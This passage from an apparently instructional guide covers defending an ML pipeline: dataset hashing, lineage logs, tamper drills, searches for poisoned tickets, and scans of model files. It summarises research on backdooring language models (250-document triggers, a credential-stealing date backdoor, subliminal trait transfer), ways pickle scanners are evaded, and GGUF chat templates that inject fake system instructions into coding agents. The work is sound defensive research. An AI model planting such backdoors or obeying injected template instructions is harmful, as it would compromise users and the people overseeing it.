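Carlini and colleagues asked every maintainer to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image, and six of the ten datasets adopted hashes. Four of the six belong to LAION, a German nonprofit. LAION (2024) confirms that it computed image hashes in March 2023 because of this research, though it mentions MD5 and SHA1, not SHA-256. LAION later also matched the image hashes, along with hashes of the links, against lists of suspected child abuse images and removed 2,236 links without opening any.

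The researchers also added hash checking to *img2dataset*, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. According to its documentation as of October 2026, the program computes a SHA-256 hash for every image by default but checks the hash only if the user turns on verification.

A tester should also ask what a published hash covers and when someone computed it. LAION had earlier released hashes of each link and caption, which would stay the same if someone replaced the image. The original files of LAION-400M no longer existed by the time of the study, so its image hashes had to come from a later download and would match any image an attacker had swapped before then. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets had included hashes before the study, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script checked them.

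Maintainers still publish datasets as links. Three such datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), web-scraped image datasets are usually released as lists of links and captions, and LAION's *Projects* includes a collection of 1.3 billion video links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) goes further and stores the images themselves, which it can do because they are in the public domain.

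For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism took 2.5 hours to detect on average, so this would have protected about 89.5% of articles from an edit made at a random moment. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would have raised the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a fix. A team that trains on Wikipedia can get much of the benefit without waiting for a fix by comparing its snapshot with the later edit history and discarding text that volunteers soon reverted.

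### When harmless content changes

Checking for exact hashes also rejects files that have changed for harmless reasons. Websites shrink pictures, convert them to newer formats and add watermarks. Web pages change even more often, because a new date, advertisement or visitor count alters the bytes. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M, one of the ten datasets, with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who required exact matches would have lost two thirds of the dataset, nearly all of it to harmless changes and dead links.

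This tradeoff came up during the paper's peer review. The reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. They said there was a good reason for this, and that LAION had made its hashes optional because many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

A looser check uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay nearly the same when a picture looks nearly the same. COYO-700M includes these hashes. They tolerate resizing but don't protect against someone trying to fool them. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) explains how an attacker can make small changes to an image to give it a perceptual hash of their choosing. For web pages, a team can extract the main text and hash only that, which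 removes the visitor counter but leaves the discarded parts unchecked. Accepting text that is 99% similar is worse, since a single altered sentence in a long article would pass.

Looser matching is still useful for sorting mismatches. The team can accept exact matches, set near matches aside for inspection and drop everything else. It can also check whether a changed file's domain has a new owner. When the researchers looked for this combination in Conceptual Captions 3M, among domains with more than ten images, they found only three to investigate. One belonged to a speculator serving advertisements, and the other two still had their original owners. The ownership check would not catch an attacker who broke into a site without buying it.

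These problems get worse with time, so the best time to save a copy is during the review, if the law permits it. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) found that 4,526 of 8,846 street-image identifiers published in January 2024 still worked in August 2026. People who rebuild an old dataset may fill such gaps with other items. The downloader in *Theia* (2026) replaced each dead link with another from the same list until it had 100,000 images. The result is usable, but it is a new dataset that needs its own review and manifest.

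### Cleaning, deduplication and labelling

Between approval and training, the company changes some tickets on purpose. Scripts remove names and duplicates, and staff add labels. The changed data can't match the hashes of the export, so the company needs other evidence that it came from the export. For every step, the software should log the hash of the input manifest, the exact version of the code, its settings, any random seed, and the hash of the output manifest. These entries form a lineage log, which an auditor can follow from the training job back to the export.

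The log alone is weak evidence against tampering, because an intruder on the cleaning machine could add a sentence to 50 replies just before the software hashed its output, and the entry would look normal. To catch this, someone reruns the step on a different machine, with the approved inputs and a fresh copy of the code, and compares the outputs. Timestamps and different library versions can cause harmless mismatches, so both runs should use the same library versions and leave timestamps out. If the fresh copy contains code the intruder altered, the rerun will repeat the tampering, so a person also has to read the code changes.

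The company can rerun the cleaning of all 50,000 tickets. A team that can't should rerun it on a random sample, drawn after the output's hash is fixed so that an intruder can't know which records to leave alone. If 50 of 50,000 records are altered, a sample of 1,000 has about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

Sampling works badly for checking deduplication, because whether a ticket is a duplicate depends on all the others. Instead, for each ticket it deletes, the script should record the surviving ticket that it duplicated, so a tester can look at the pairs. Other deletions need a logged reason too. In the crawl described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), 76.1% of attempted downloads succeeded but only 39.6% yielded usable images, mainly because of a minimum-size rule. Without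 recorded reasons, a few thousand malicious deletions would be impossible to find among losses that large.

People do not label the same data identically twice. The company can have a second person relabel a sample, then look for disagreements that cluster around one labeller or one product. Labels from a hosted AI model are not reliably repeatable either. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* reports different responses from the same named model in two batches. The study therefore stored every response in a cache addressed by hash, so anyone can repeat the later calculations without querying the model again.

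### A tamper drill

The company can test these controls by having an authorised tester alter a few approved records. The tester makes harmless edits, such as misspelling a product name, in a trial copy that goes through the same storage, scripts and training software as the real data, and keeps a private list of the changes. The people who run the pipeline should not know when the test will take place.

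| What the tester does | What should catch it | Likely fault if nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one word in a stored ticket, then resets the file's modification time | Hash check at the next hand-over | The check reuses saved hashes |
| Deletes one ticket and duplicates another | Record count and order in the manifest | The check only asks whether each hash is on the list |
| Swaps the labels of two tickets | Hash of ticket and label together | Labels are outside the hash |
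| Changes a ticket and edits the manifest to match | Signature on the manifest | The job never verifies the signature |
| Restores an older set with its genuine manifest | Manifest hash in the job's instructions | The job accepts any signed manifest |
| Changes a ticket on the training machine | Check as the job reads the data | The job reads an unchecked local copy |
| Changes cleaned tickets before the software hashes them | Rerun of the cleaning step | The sample was too small, or nobody did the rerun |

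For each change, the tester notes which control raised an alarm, who received it and whether training stopped. An alarm that nobody reads for a week counts as a failure. The tester should also run the unaltered set once to check for false alarms, because staff will soon switch off a check that rejects good data. The tester then restores the copy, confirms that its root hash matches the signed one, and deletes any model trained during the drill.

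A hash check doesn't miss changes at random, so even one missed change in the first six rows points to a fault to find and fix. The result in the last row does depend on chance if the company reruns only a sample. A rerun of 3,000 sampled tickets would catch a single altered ticket only 6% of the time, so the tester should alter about 50.

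## Searching training data for planted examples

Hash checks cannot detect malicious tickets that a customer filed before the company approved the training set, so the company has to search the text of the tickets. This is harder when an attacker needs only a few of them.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 6 and 260 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). They scattered 100, 250 or 500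 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, to which a model gives the probabilities p,

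perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of even choices among 20 tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest model, where the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and on the largest, where they made up 0.00016%.

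The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the company's position. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. So 50 malicious tickets are near the range that has worked, and diluting them with 49,950 others gives little protection. The training settings mattered more than the size of the training set. The learning rate controls how far each example shifts the weights, and cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed in the smallest set from 20 to 90.

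Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, tested only simple behaviours, and did not establish whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small trial, corrective training nearly removed the language-switching backdoor from one model, though the trainers knew which behaviour to correct. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a gibberish backdoor does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

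Two teams tested more harmful behaviours in 2026, and both needed more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the training set. The team counted only backdoors that worked at least 90% of the time, so weaker ones may have appeared with fewer examples.

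Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts that contained the trigger. That figure comes from a single training run and is mostly noise around a weak effect, since a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. With 200 times the original amount of poison and a different trigger, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of single attempts.

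The number 250 is therefore not a general threshold. Planting a simple behaviour can take a few dozen examples in fine-tuning or a few hundred in training from scratch, and complicated behaviours seem to take more. Anthropic also doubts that the number of examples needed is an attacker's main obstacle, because getting a chosen page into a training set is harder than making the page longer.

### What reading a sample can show

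If a share p of the items is poisoned and a reviewer draws n at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned item, the sample size n has to be about 3/p, where p is the fraction of items poisoned. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has about a 2.5% chance of including one. Reaching 95% takes a sample of about 1.2 million, which one person would need about 20 years to read at two minutes per document. If 250 of the company's 50,000 tickets were poisoned, a sample of about 600 would be enough, and reading it would take 20 hours. If only 50 were poisoned, the company would need to sample nearly 3,000, as in the rerun of the cleaning step.

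These figures give the chance that a reader sees a poisoned ticket, but the reader must also recognise it. Suppose a ticket asks about returning a kettle and mentions an unfamiliar product name, and the reply gives a return period of 60 days when the policy is 30. A reader who doesn't know the policy by heart would see an ordinary exchange. If readers recognise one poisoned ticket in five, the 600 becomes 3,000. Some of the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues used resembled programmers' routine notes, which few reviewers would find suspicious.

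Recognising one planted ticket helps a lot, however, because staff can then search for others with the same phrase, link, account or date. They are also more likely to notice something odd if they read all of one customer's tickets together, next to the relevant policy, rather than reading tickets at random.

### Repeated phrases and strange text

An attacker who files 50 tickets may reuse most of the wording, so a search for near-duplicates is a cheap place to start. A program cuts each ticket into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of tickets A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

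J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among 50,000 tickets would take 1.25 billion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. It applies a hash function to every run in a ticket and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two tickets have the same smallest result equals J, so repeating this with a hundred hash functions gives a good estimate of J from a hundred numbers per ticket. The program then fully compares only the tickets that share many of these numbers. Most of the clusters it finds will be harmless, such as standard replies and forwarded notices about an outage. Deleting all but one ticket from each cluster also reduces an attack made of 50 near-identical tickets to one, even if nobody notices the attack.

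If the attacker rewords every ticket but uses a fixed phrase as the trigger, that phrase has to recur. The program counts how many tickets contain each phrase of up to five words and compares the counts with last year's. New products and new faults also produce new phrases, so a new phrase alone is weak evidence of tampering. It is more suspicious if it goes with an unusual reply. For example, "Velmora" might appear in 50 tickets, with the same link in 48 of the replies and in only three other tickets. The search should cover replies as well as questions, because the attacker usually has to show the model what to do. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned documents varied widely in topic and style, but all of them contained a command with the same web address. A count would easily find that address in a collection of 50,000 tickets, but in a web-scale corpus it would be one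 of a great many addresses repeated thousands of times for ordinary reasons.

Some triggers leave no fixed phrase in the training data to count. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, includes a model whose trigger is "Joe Biden", although its poisoned training prompts contain only related terms such as "POTUS Joe". Another of its triggers is a prompt written in Generation Z slang. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, without changing the wording.

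Perplexity filters take the opposite approach and look for text that is hard to predict. A small language model that the company trusts computes the perplexity of each ticket, and staff read the highest scorers. The filter has to work on short windows of text. If an attacker replaces five tokens in a 500-token ticket that has a perplexity of 20, and each new token has a probability of about one in 160,000, the perplexity of the whole ticket rises only to 22. In a ten-token window that contains all five, it is about 1,800. ONION, a 2021 method, deletes each word in turn, recomputes the perplexity, and flags words whose removal makes the rest much easier to predict.

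Such a filter should easily catch the random tokens in the 250-document experiments, but it would do worse on real attacks. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary data is full of anomalies that cause false alarms. Support tickets have especially many, including serial numbers, error logs and messages in several languages. The filter would also miss fluent poison, which has a normal score. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write their poisoned documents. Those that stated the attacker's rule in plain prose worked better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could have recognised by their format.

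### Checking that the answer fits the question

A poisoned ticket often pairs an ordinary question with the wrong answer or label. To look for such tickets, the company can divide the tickets into five parts, train a model on four of them, and use it to predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this for each part, so that every ticket gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Staff then read the tickets whose existing labels the models gave the lowest probability.

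The division should keep all of one customer's tickets in the same part. If the attacker's 50 tickets are spread over all five parts, each model trains on about 40 of them and may learn the false rule. If it does, it will predict the false label for the other ten. An attacker with many accounts can defeat this precaution, so it helps to divide the tickets by date as well and compare the results.

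Free-text replies have no fixed set of labels, so the company can have a language model read the customer's message, the reply and the relevant policy, and judge whether the reply follows the policy. The customer's message may contain instructions aimed at the model, so the model should have no tools and should answer in a fixed format. Any answer that does not fit the format should count as an alarm.

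Pallakonda and colleagues tested a check of this general kind. A small classifier first rates how dangerous each command in a conversation looks. A language model then reads the conversation around the worst-rated commands and decides whether the user's request justified them. The team built the check to monitor agents at work, but evaluated it on the conversations used to train the poisoned models, so the result also indicates how well it might filter training data. It caught every malicious command in a set of 10,007 commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. Every malicious command was the same upload to the same address, so the experiment shows that the check recognises one attack in many settings but provides little evidence about other attacks.

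This check looks for wrong answers, so it misses poisoned examples whose answers are correct. Researchers have built such "clean-label" attacks on image classifiers by altering the pictures and leaving the right labels in place. The check also cannot be used on web pages in a pretraining corpus, because they have no labels or replies.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Poisoned tickets with different wording may still look alike inside a model that has learned the backdoor, because the model has learned to respond to all of them in the same way. Tran, Li and Madry used this in 2018 to find poisoned pictures in the training sets of image classifiers, with a method they called spectral signatures. Adapted to the tickets, the calculation goes as follows:

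1. Fine-tune a trial model on all the tickets.
2. Run each ticket through it again and record the vector rᵢ that one of the last layers produces at the end of the customer's message. In an 8-billion-parameter model this is typically a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Divide the tickets into groups, such as one per product, and subtract the group's average vector r̄ from each.
4. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the results vary most. This is the v that maximises Σ ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², and standard software computes it as the top singular vector.
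5. Give each ticket the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², remove the tickets with the highest scores, and train again.

Tran and colleagues removed one and a half times as many examples as the most poison they expected.

The method assumes that the poison accounts for the largest variation in its group, which is hard to satisfy when poison is rare. If a share ε of the group is poisoned, and the average poisoned vector lies a distance Δ from the average clean one, the poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between them. If clean tickets have a variance of σ² along their own most variable direction, the poison dominates only when Δ is greater than about σ/√ε, which is 32 standard deviations for 50 poisoned tickets among 50,000. At smaller distances, v will probably reflect a harmless difference, such as that between billing questions and repairs, and the company will delete harmless tickets.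 Grouping helps a great deal if the attack concerns one product, because the required distance falls to about 4.5 standard deviations when the same 50 tickets are in a group of 1,000.

Activation clustering, also from 2018, starts with the same vectors. A program compresses each vector to about ten numbers, then uses the k-means algorithm to split each group of tickets into two clusters. K-means picks two centres, assigns each ticket to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its tickets, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Staff then read a sample from any cluster that is unusually small and compact. They need to read it because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean group, which may divide into refunds and repairs.

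Neither method can work unless the trial model has learned the backdoor, and one training run may not ensure this. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, changing only the random seed. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The company should therefore repeat the calculation on several trial models. It should also be wary of good results published for classifiers, whose labels supply natural groups. An assistant that writes free text has no such groups, so the tester must choose them, and that choice can decide whether the method finds anything.

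### Tracing influence and leaving a source out

Influence estimates start from a suspicious output and work back to the training examples behind it. Suppose the trial assistant recommends a strange website. Let L be the loss, which measures how far a prediction missed, and ∇L its gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. A training step on ticket z with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L(z). This reduces the loss on the suspicious output t by approximately η∇L(z) · ∇L(t), or in other words makes that output more likely whenever the product is positive. Adding up the products over several saved stages k of the training gives

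influence of z on t ≈ Σₖ ηₖ ∇Lₖ(z) · ∇Lₖ(t)

Staff read the tickets with the highest values, remove the bad ones and train again. If the assistant still recommends the website, the ranking missed something. For a large model, each gradient contains billions of numbers, so practical versions compress the gradients or compute them only for the weights of a small adapter. The estimates can be wrong when many poisoned tickets each contribute a little, or when long and unusual tickets have large gradients regardless of the output. The main drawback is that a company that has never triggered the backdoor has no output to trace, so the method is more useful for investigating an incident than for clearing a dataset.

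To judge a whole source, such as a purchased set of tickets, the company can train one small model with it and another without it, and compare their answers to the same prompts. The 250-document study supports using small models, since its smallest model learned the backdoor from the same number of documents as its largest. To save money, the tester should cut down the trusted data but keep the suspect source whole. Training on 1% of everything would reduce 250 poisoned documents to two or three, too few for any model to learn the backdoor.

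Tests on small models can still miss an attack that works on the full-sized one. Hu and colleagues found that the same share of poisoned data gave the attack a success rate of 13.1% in a 0.6-billion-parameter agent, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, again counting the best of 32 attempts. The smallest agent's results ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% across three runs. The trial models should therefore be as close to the final size as the budget allows, with several runs on each side of the comparison.

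The choice of prompts matters as much. Standard benchmarks don't reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average and the clean one 58.3%. Prompts taken from the suspect source work better, because if the source contains a trigger phrase, some of its questions will too.

### Poison that no reader could see

Some training data can pass on a trait that even a perfect reader would not detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on them. This second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a model that had learned to give harmful answers also passed on some of that tendency, even after the researchers removed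 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that a better filter could detect. The instructed model's outputs differ very slightly from the original's, in ways that depend on its weights. Training a copy of the original to reproduce these outputs moves its weights in the same direction, including those that affect which animal it prefers. The researchers proved a version of this for a single small training step.

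This matters to the company if it adds model-written tickets or replies to its training set. It helps to find out which model wrote them, what that model descends from, and who trained or instructed it. If the writer and the company's assistant come from the same base model, the company should use the data only if it trusts whoever controlled the writer. Comparing versions of the assistant trained with and without the data can reveal a changed preference, such as one about owls, but only if someone tests for that preference.

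Poisoned training text can also omit both the trigger and the bad reply. Souly and colleagues mention a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that optimises training text to teach a model a particular response to a particular prompt without including either. Searches for triggers and bad replies would miss this text.

### Rewriting everything instead

The company could have a language model rewrite all 50,000 tickets instead of trying to identify the poisoned ones. Rewriting a ticket while keeping its meaning tends to remove an odd phrase or a telltale style. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tests this on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of backdoor. For each training example, the method finds the most similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide.

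Without a defence, the backdoors worked 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting with the harmless examples reduced this to 30.7%, and rewriting without them reduced it to 40.2%. The best of four defences that act during or after training reduced it to 49.0%. In a timed trial, rewriting lengthened the whole process by 38.5%. When the researchers rewrote a clean instruction set and trained on the result, average scores on seven general benchmarks did not fall for any model.

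Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 2% of which were malicious. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training and 72.0% after it. With rewriting, it complied with 33.4% after training.

This method weakens an unknown attack but does not replace the searches, because an attacker can still use a backdoor that works 30.7% of the time. Halloran and Bhatt prove that the harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much. They did not test poison that states its rule as an ordinary fact, such as a ticket that gives a false 60-day return period. A faithful rewrite of that ticket would probably keep the 60 days.

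General benchmarks would also miss the damage that matters most to a support team, such as a changed part number or a missing warning. The company should compare names, numbers and links before and after rewriting, and give the rewritten set its own manifest. It also has to trust the rewriting model, which now influences every example. Halloran and Bhatt used a community model from a hub, modified so that it would not refuse requests. A rewriter that shares a base model with the assistant might also pass on its traits, as the owl-loving model did.

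### Measuring how much the search misses

For the tickets, the company requires its detector to catch at least 255 of 300 planted imitations, including at least 75 of the 100 in each style of attack. Several content searches complicate this test because they detect groups of tickets. A phrase count that would miss a made-up trigger word in 10 tickets may find it in 100, so planting the same word in all 100 imitations of one style would make the search look better than it is. The tester should plant the imitations in batches no larger than the attack the company fears, use a different trigger in each batch, and record how many batches each search finds.

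Suppose she plants five batches of 20 in each style and gets these invented results:

| Imitation attack (100 seeds each) | Phrase count | Perplexity filter | Reply check | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word, nonsense reply | 100 | 91 | 88 | 100 |
| Ordinary phrase, wrong return period | 40 | 2 | 74 | 84 |
| Informal style, wrong return period | 0 | 5 | 69 | 71 |

The three searches together catch 255 seeds, exactly the required total, for an overall miss rate of 15%. They still fail because they catch only 71 of the seeds with a stylistic trigger. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phrase count was tested on only five batches. It found all five, but a search that misses 45% of such batches would do the same about one time in twenty. The perplexity filter and the reply check score each ticket separately, so their hundred seeds are closer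 to a hundred separate trials.

False alarms also add up across searches. If each of the three searches wrongly flags a different 0.5% of ordinary tickets, the total is 1.5%, above the 1% that the criterion allows. The tester should measure the combined false alarm rate on tickets not used to set the thresholds.

Based on the third row, if an attacker planted 50 tickets with a stylistic trigger, the searches would miss roughly 15. That is fewer than the 20 needed in the GPT-3.5 experiments at their highest learning rate, but those experiments used a different model and a different behaviour. Again, a trial model would show whether 15 are enough, but whatever the result, the company's own rule bars it from starting the real training yet. It could flag more replies for staff to read, though this would produce more false alarms. It could then repeat the test with new seeds, since thresholds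 adjusted to catch the old seeds would do well on them.

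## Scanning model files before loading them

Training software reads the company's tickets as plain text. The downloaded base model is riskier to open, because some model files contain code that runs when they load. The company has to scan the model before any program loads it. The scan checks for hostile code and altered templates, but not for backdoors in the weights.

### How loading a file can run code

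A Python program holds data as objects, which can be anything from a date to an entire model. Pickle saves an object as a list of steps for rebuilding it, and Python loads the object by carrying out those steps. It keeps the intermediate results in a pile called a stack. For the date 5 March 2026, the steps amount to this:

1. Find the function `date` in Python's `datetime` module and put it on the stack.
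2. Put the numbers 2026, 3 and 5 on the stack.
3. Call the function with those numbers, and replace them all with the result.
4. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

The format does not restrict step 1 to functions that build data. If someone changes step 1 to name the function that runs operating-system commands, and replaces the numbers with the command for listing a folder, Python will list the folder. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, inserted this harmless command into the file of a small model that recognises handwritten digits. An attacker can keep the steps that rebuild the model, so the user still gets a working model and may notice nothing.

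Programmers have known about the danger since at least 2011, but pickle is still common. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, surveyed the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file and 21% offered the model in no other format. Pickle files are often hard to recognize by name, because PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, puts a pickle inside files that end in .bin, .pt or .pth. A repository can also offer its weights in a safe format and still include a pickle. People who fine-tune language models often upload one called training_args.bin, which records their training settings. The company does not need that file to run the model and should not download it.

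### Scripts, templates and faulty readers

Some repositories supply their own Python code because the model has an unusual design. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. With the setting on, the configuration file specifies which code the library loads, so changing one line of that file can make the library run a different script.

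The fake Privacy Filter repository of May 2026 told users to run a script themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could therefore change what the script did without editing the repository, and a scan of the repository would not have examined the final malware. Six other repositories had a similar script. A reviewer should reject any loading script that downloads further code, regardless of what it downloads during the review.

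Models built with Keras, another machine learning library, can contain a "Lambda layer", which holds an arbitrary function. Casey and colleagues warn that loading such a model can run the function. Versions of Keras after 2.13 require the loading program to define the function, but an attacker can supply that program too. Files in two other formats, ONNX and TorchScript, can carry hostile code in their metadata, but that code runs only when a separate script executes it.

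A format that holds no code can still be dangerous if the program that reads it is faulty. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, begins with descriptive data and a table of where each block of weights is stored. If a piece of text is listed as 10 characters long but contains 10,000, a program that doesn't check the length may write the excess over other parts of its memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to run code. The software company Databricks reported several memory flaws in a GGUF-reading program in 2024. A scanner that looks for suspicious functions cannot detect such a file, because the file names no functions. Keeping the program that reads the file up to date and running it in isolation give better protection.

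GGUF files also contain the chat template. Before anyone had found a poisoned template, Pillar Security described how an attacker could create one, and warned that a hub page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Hodgkinson, a researcher at the data company Splunk, describes in *Trust at Inference Time* how he searched about 156,000 GGUF models for poisoned templates in January 2026. He fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the template. After removing duplicates, he had about 50 templates to read, and none was malicious.

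Hodgkinson's method would have missed the two trojans that malspark found in November because, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), they sat at the end of the files. The other three malicious models from malspark's scan targeted coding agents, which can run commands on the user's computer. The Hong Kong reporter 黃 explains in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that when the user's message contained certain words, the models' templates added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. A test conversation without those words would have looked normal. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day, Ollama, another service for distributing models, still offered a file with the same hash as one from those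 repositories.

### Blocking known-bad functions

The simplest scanners read a pickle file's instructions without executing them, and flag the file if the instructions refer to a function on a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face runs two such scanners, picklescan and ModelScan, on uploaded files.

A scanner's list of dangerous functions can never be complete, because many of Python's countless libraries contain a function that an attacker could misuse. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this by uploading a test file to Hugging Face that could replace the model with another one from the internet. None of the site's scanners flagged it. When Kellas and colleagues gave ModelScan 84 malicious files, it missed nine. Five of them used functions that were not on the list, and three loaded further code in ways that could not be detected by reading the file. The scanner stopped reading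 the last file at an early end marker.

A scanner may also read a file differently from the software that loads it. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had passed. The models used an unusual form of compression and contained broken pickles. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* explains that picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, whereas Python runs each instruction as it reads it. Malicious instructions near the start therefore ran before Python reached the damaged part. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than an active attack. Hugging Face removed them and improved picklescan's handling of broken files, but in December 2025 JFrog disclosed three more flaws in the scanner that could let a malicious file pass as clean.

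Sometimes a scanner gives no result. In March 2026 someone uploaded a fake copy of Qwen2, a family of language models, to Hugging Face. It contained only a pickle that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. According to the self-published report *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), people downloaded it 108 times in three days, while every scanner on the site either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue. A team should treat a queued, failed or unsupported scan as an alarm. It should also check the file's size, since this one was 10.2 kilobytes and even the smallest Qwen2 model takes up about a gigabyte.

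Blocklists also cause false alarms, because they check which functions a file uses but not what it uses them for. Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object, is useful to attackers but also appears in harmless `training_args.bin` files. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that about 98% of "unsafe" labels on Hugging Face are wrong. Users who see so many false warnings will learn to ignore them.

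### Allowing only known-good functions

An allowlist instead rejects any function that is not on it. The tool's makers have to list only the functions that ordinary models need, which are far fewer than those an attacker might use. Trail of Bits built an allowlist for Fickling, its pickle scanner, from 3,000 files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start loading another saved object.

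Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes the firm's own test of the tool, which used clean files from Hugging Face and malicious files made by injecting payloads into clean ones. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The design nearly guarantees the first result, because almost any injected payload has to name a function that is not on Fickling's list of allowed functions. The test provides little evidence about whether someone could misuse a function that is on the list. A team with unusual models may also find that Fickling flags more than 1% of its clean files, because both the list and the test drew on public Hugging Face files.

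PyTorch has an allowlist inside its loader, and has used it by default since version 2.6. Some libraries switch it off so that their older models will load, so a tester should confirm that it is on. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, writes a separate allowlist for each library. It reads the library's source code, works out which functions a model of the expected type needs, and blocks the rest during loading. This takes about 14 seconds per library. The team compared it with three other tools on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones:

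| Tool | How it works | Malicious files missed | Harmless files refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | reads the file, blocks listed functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | loads the file and watches for four kinds of system call | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's strict loader | one fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | an allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

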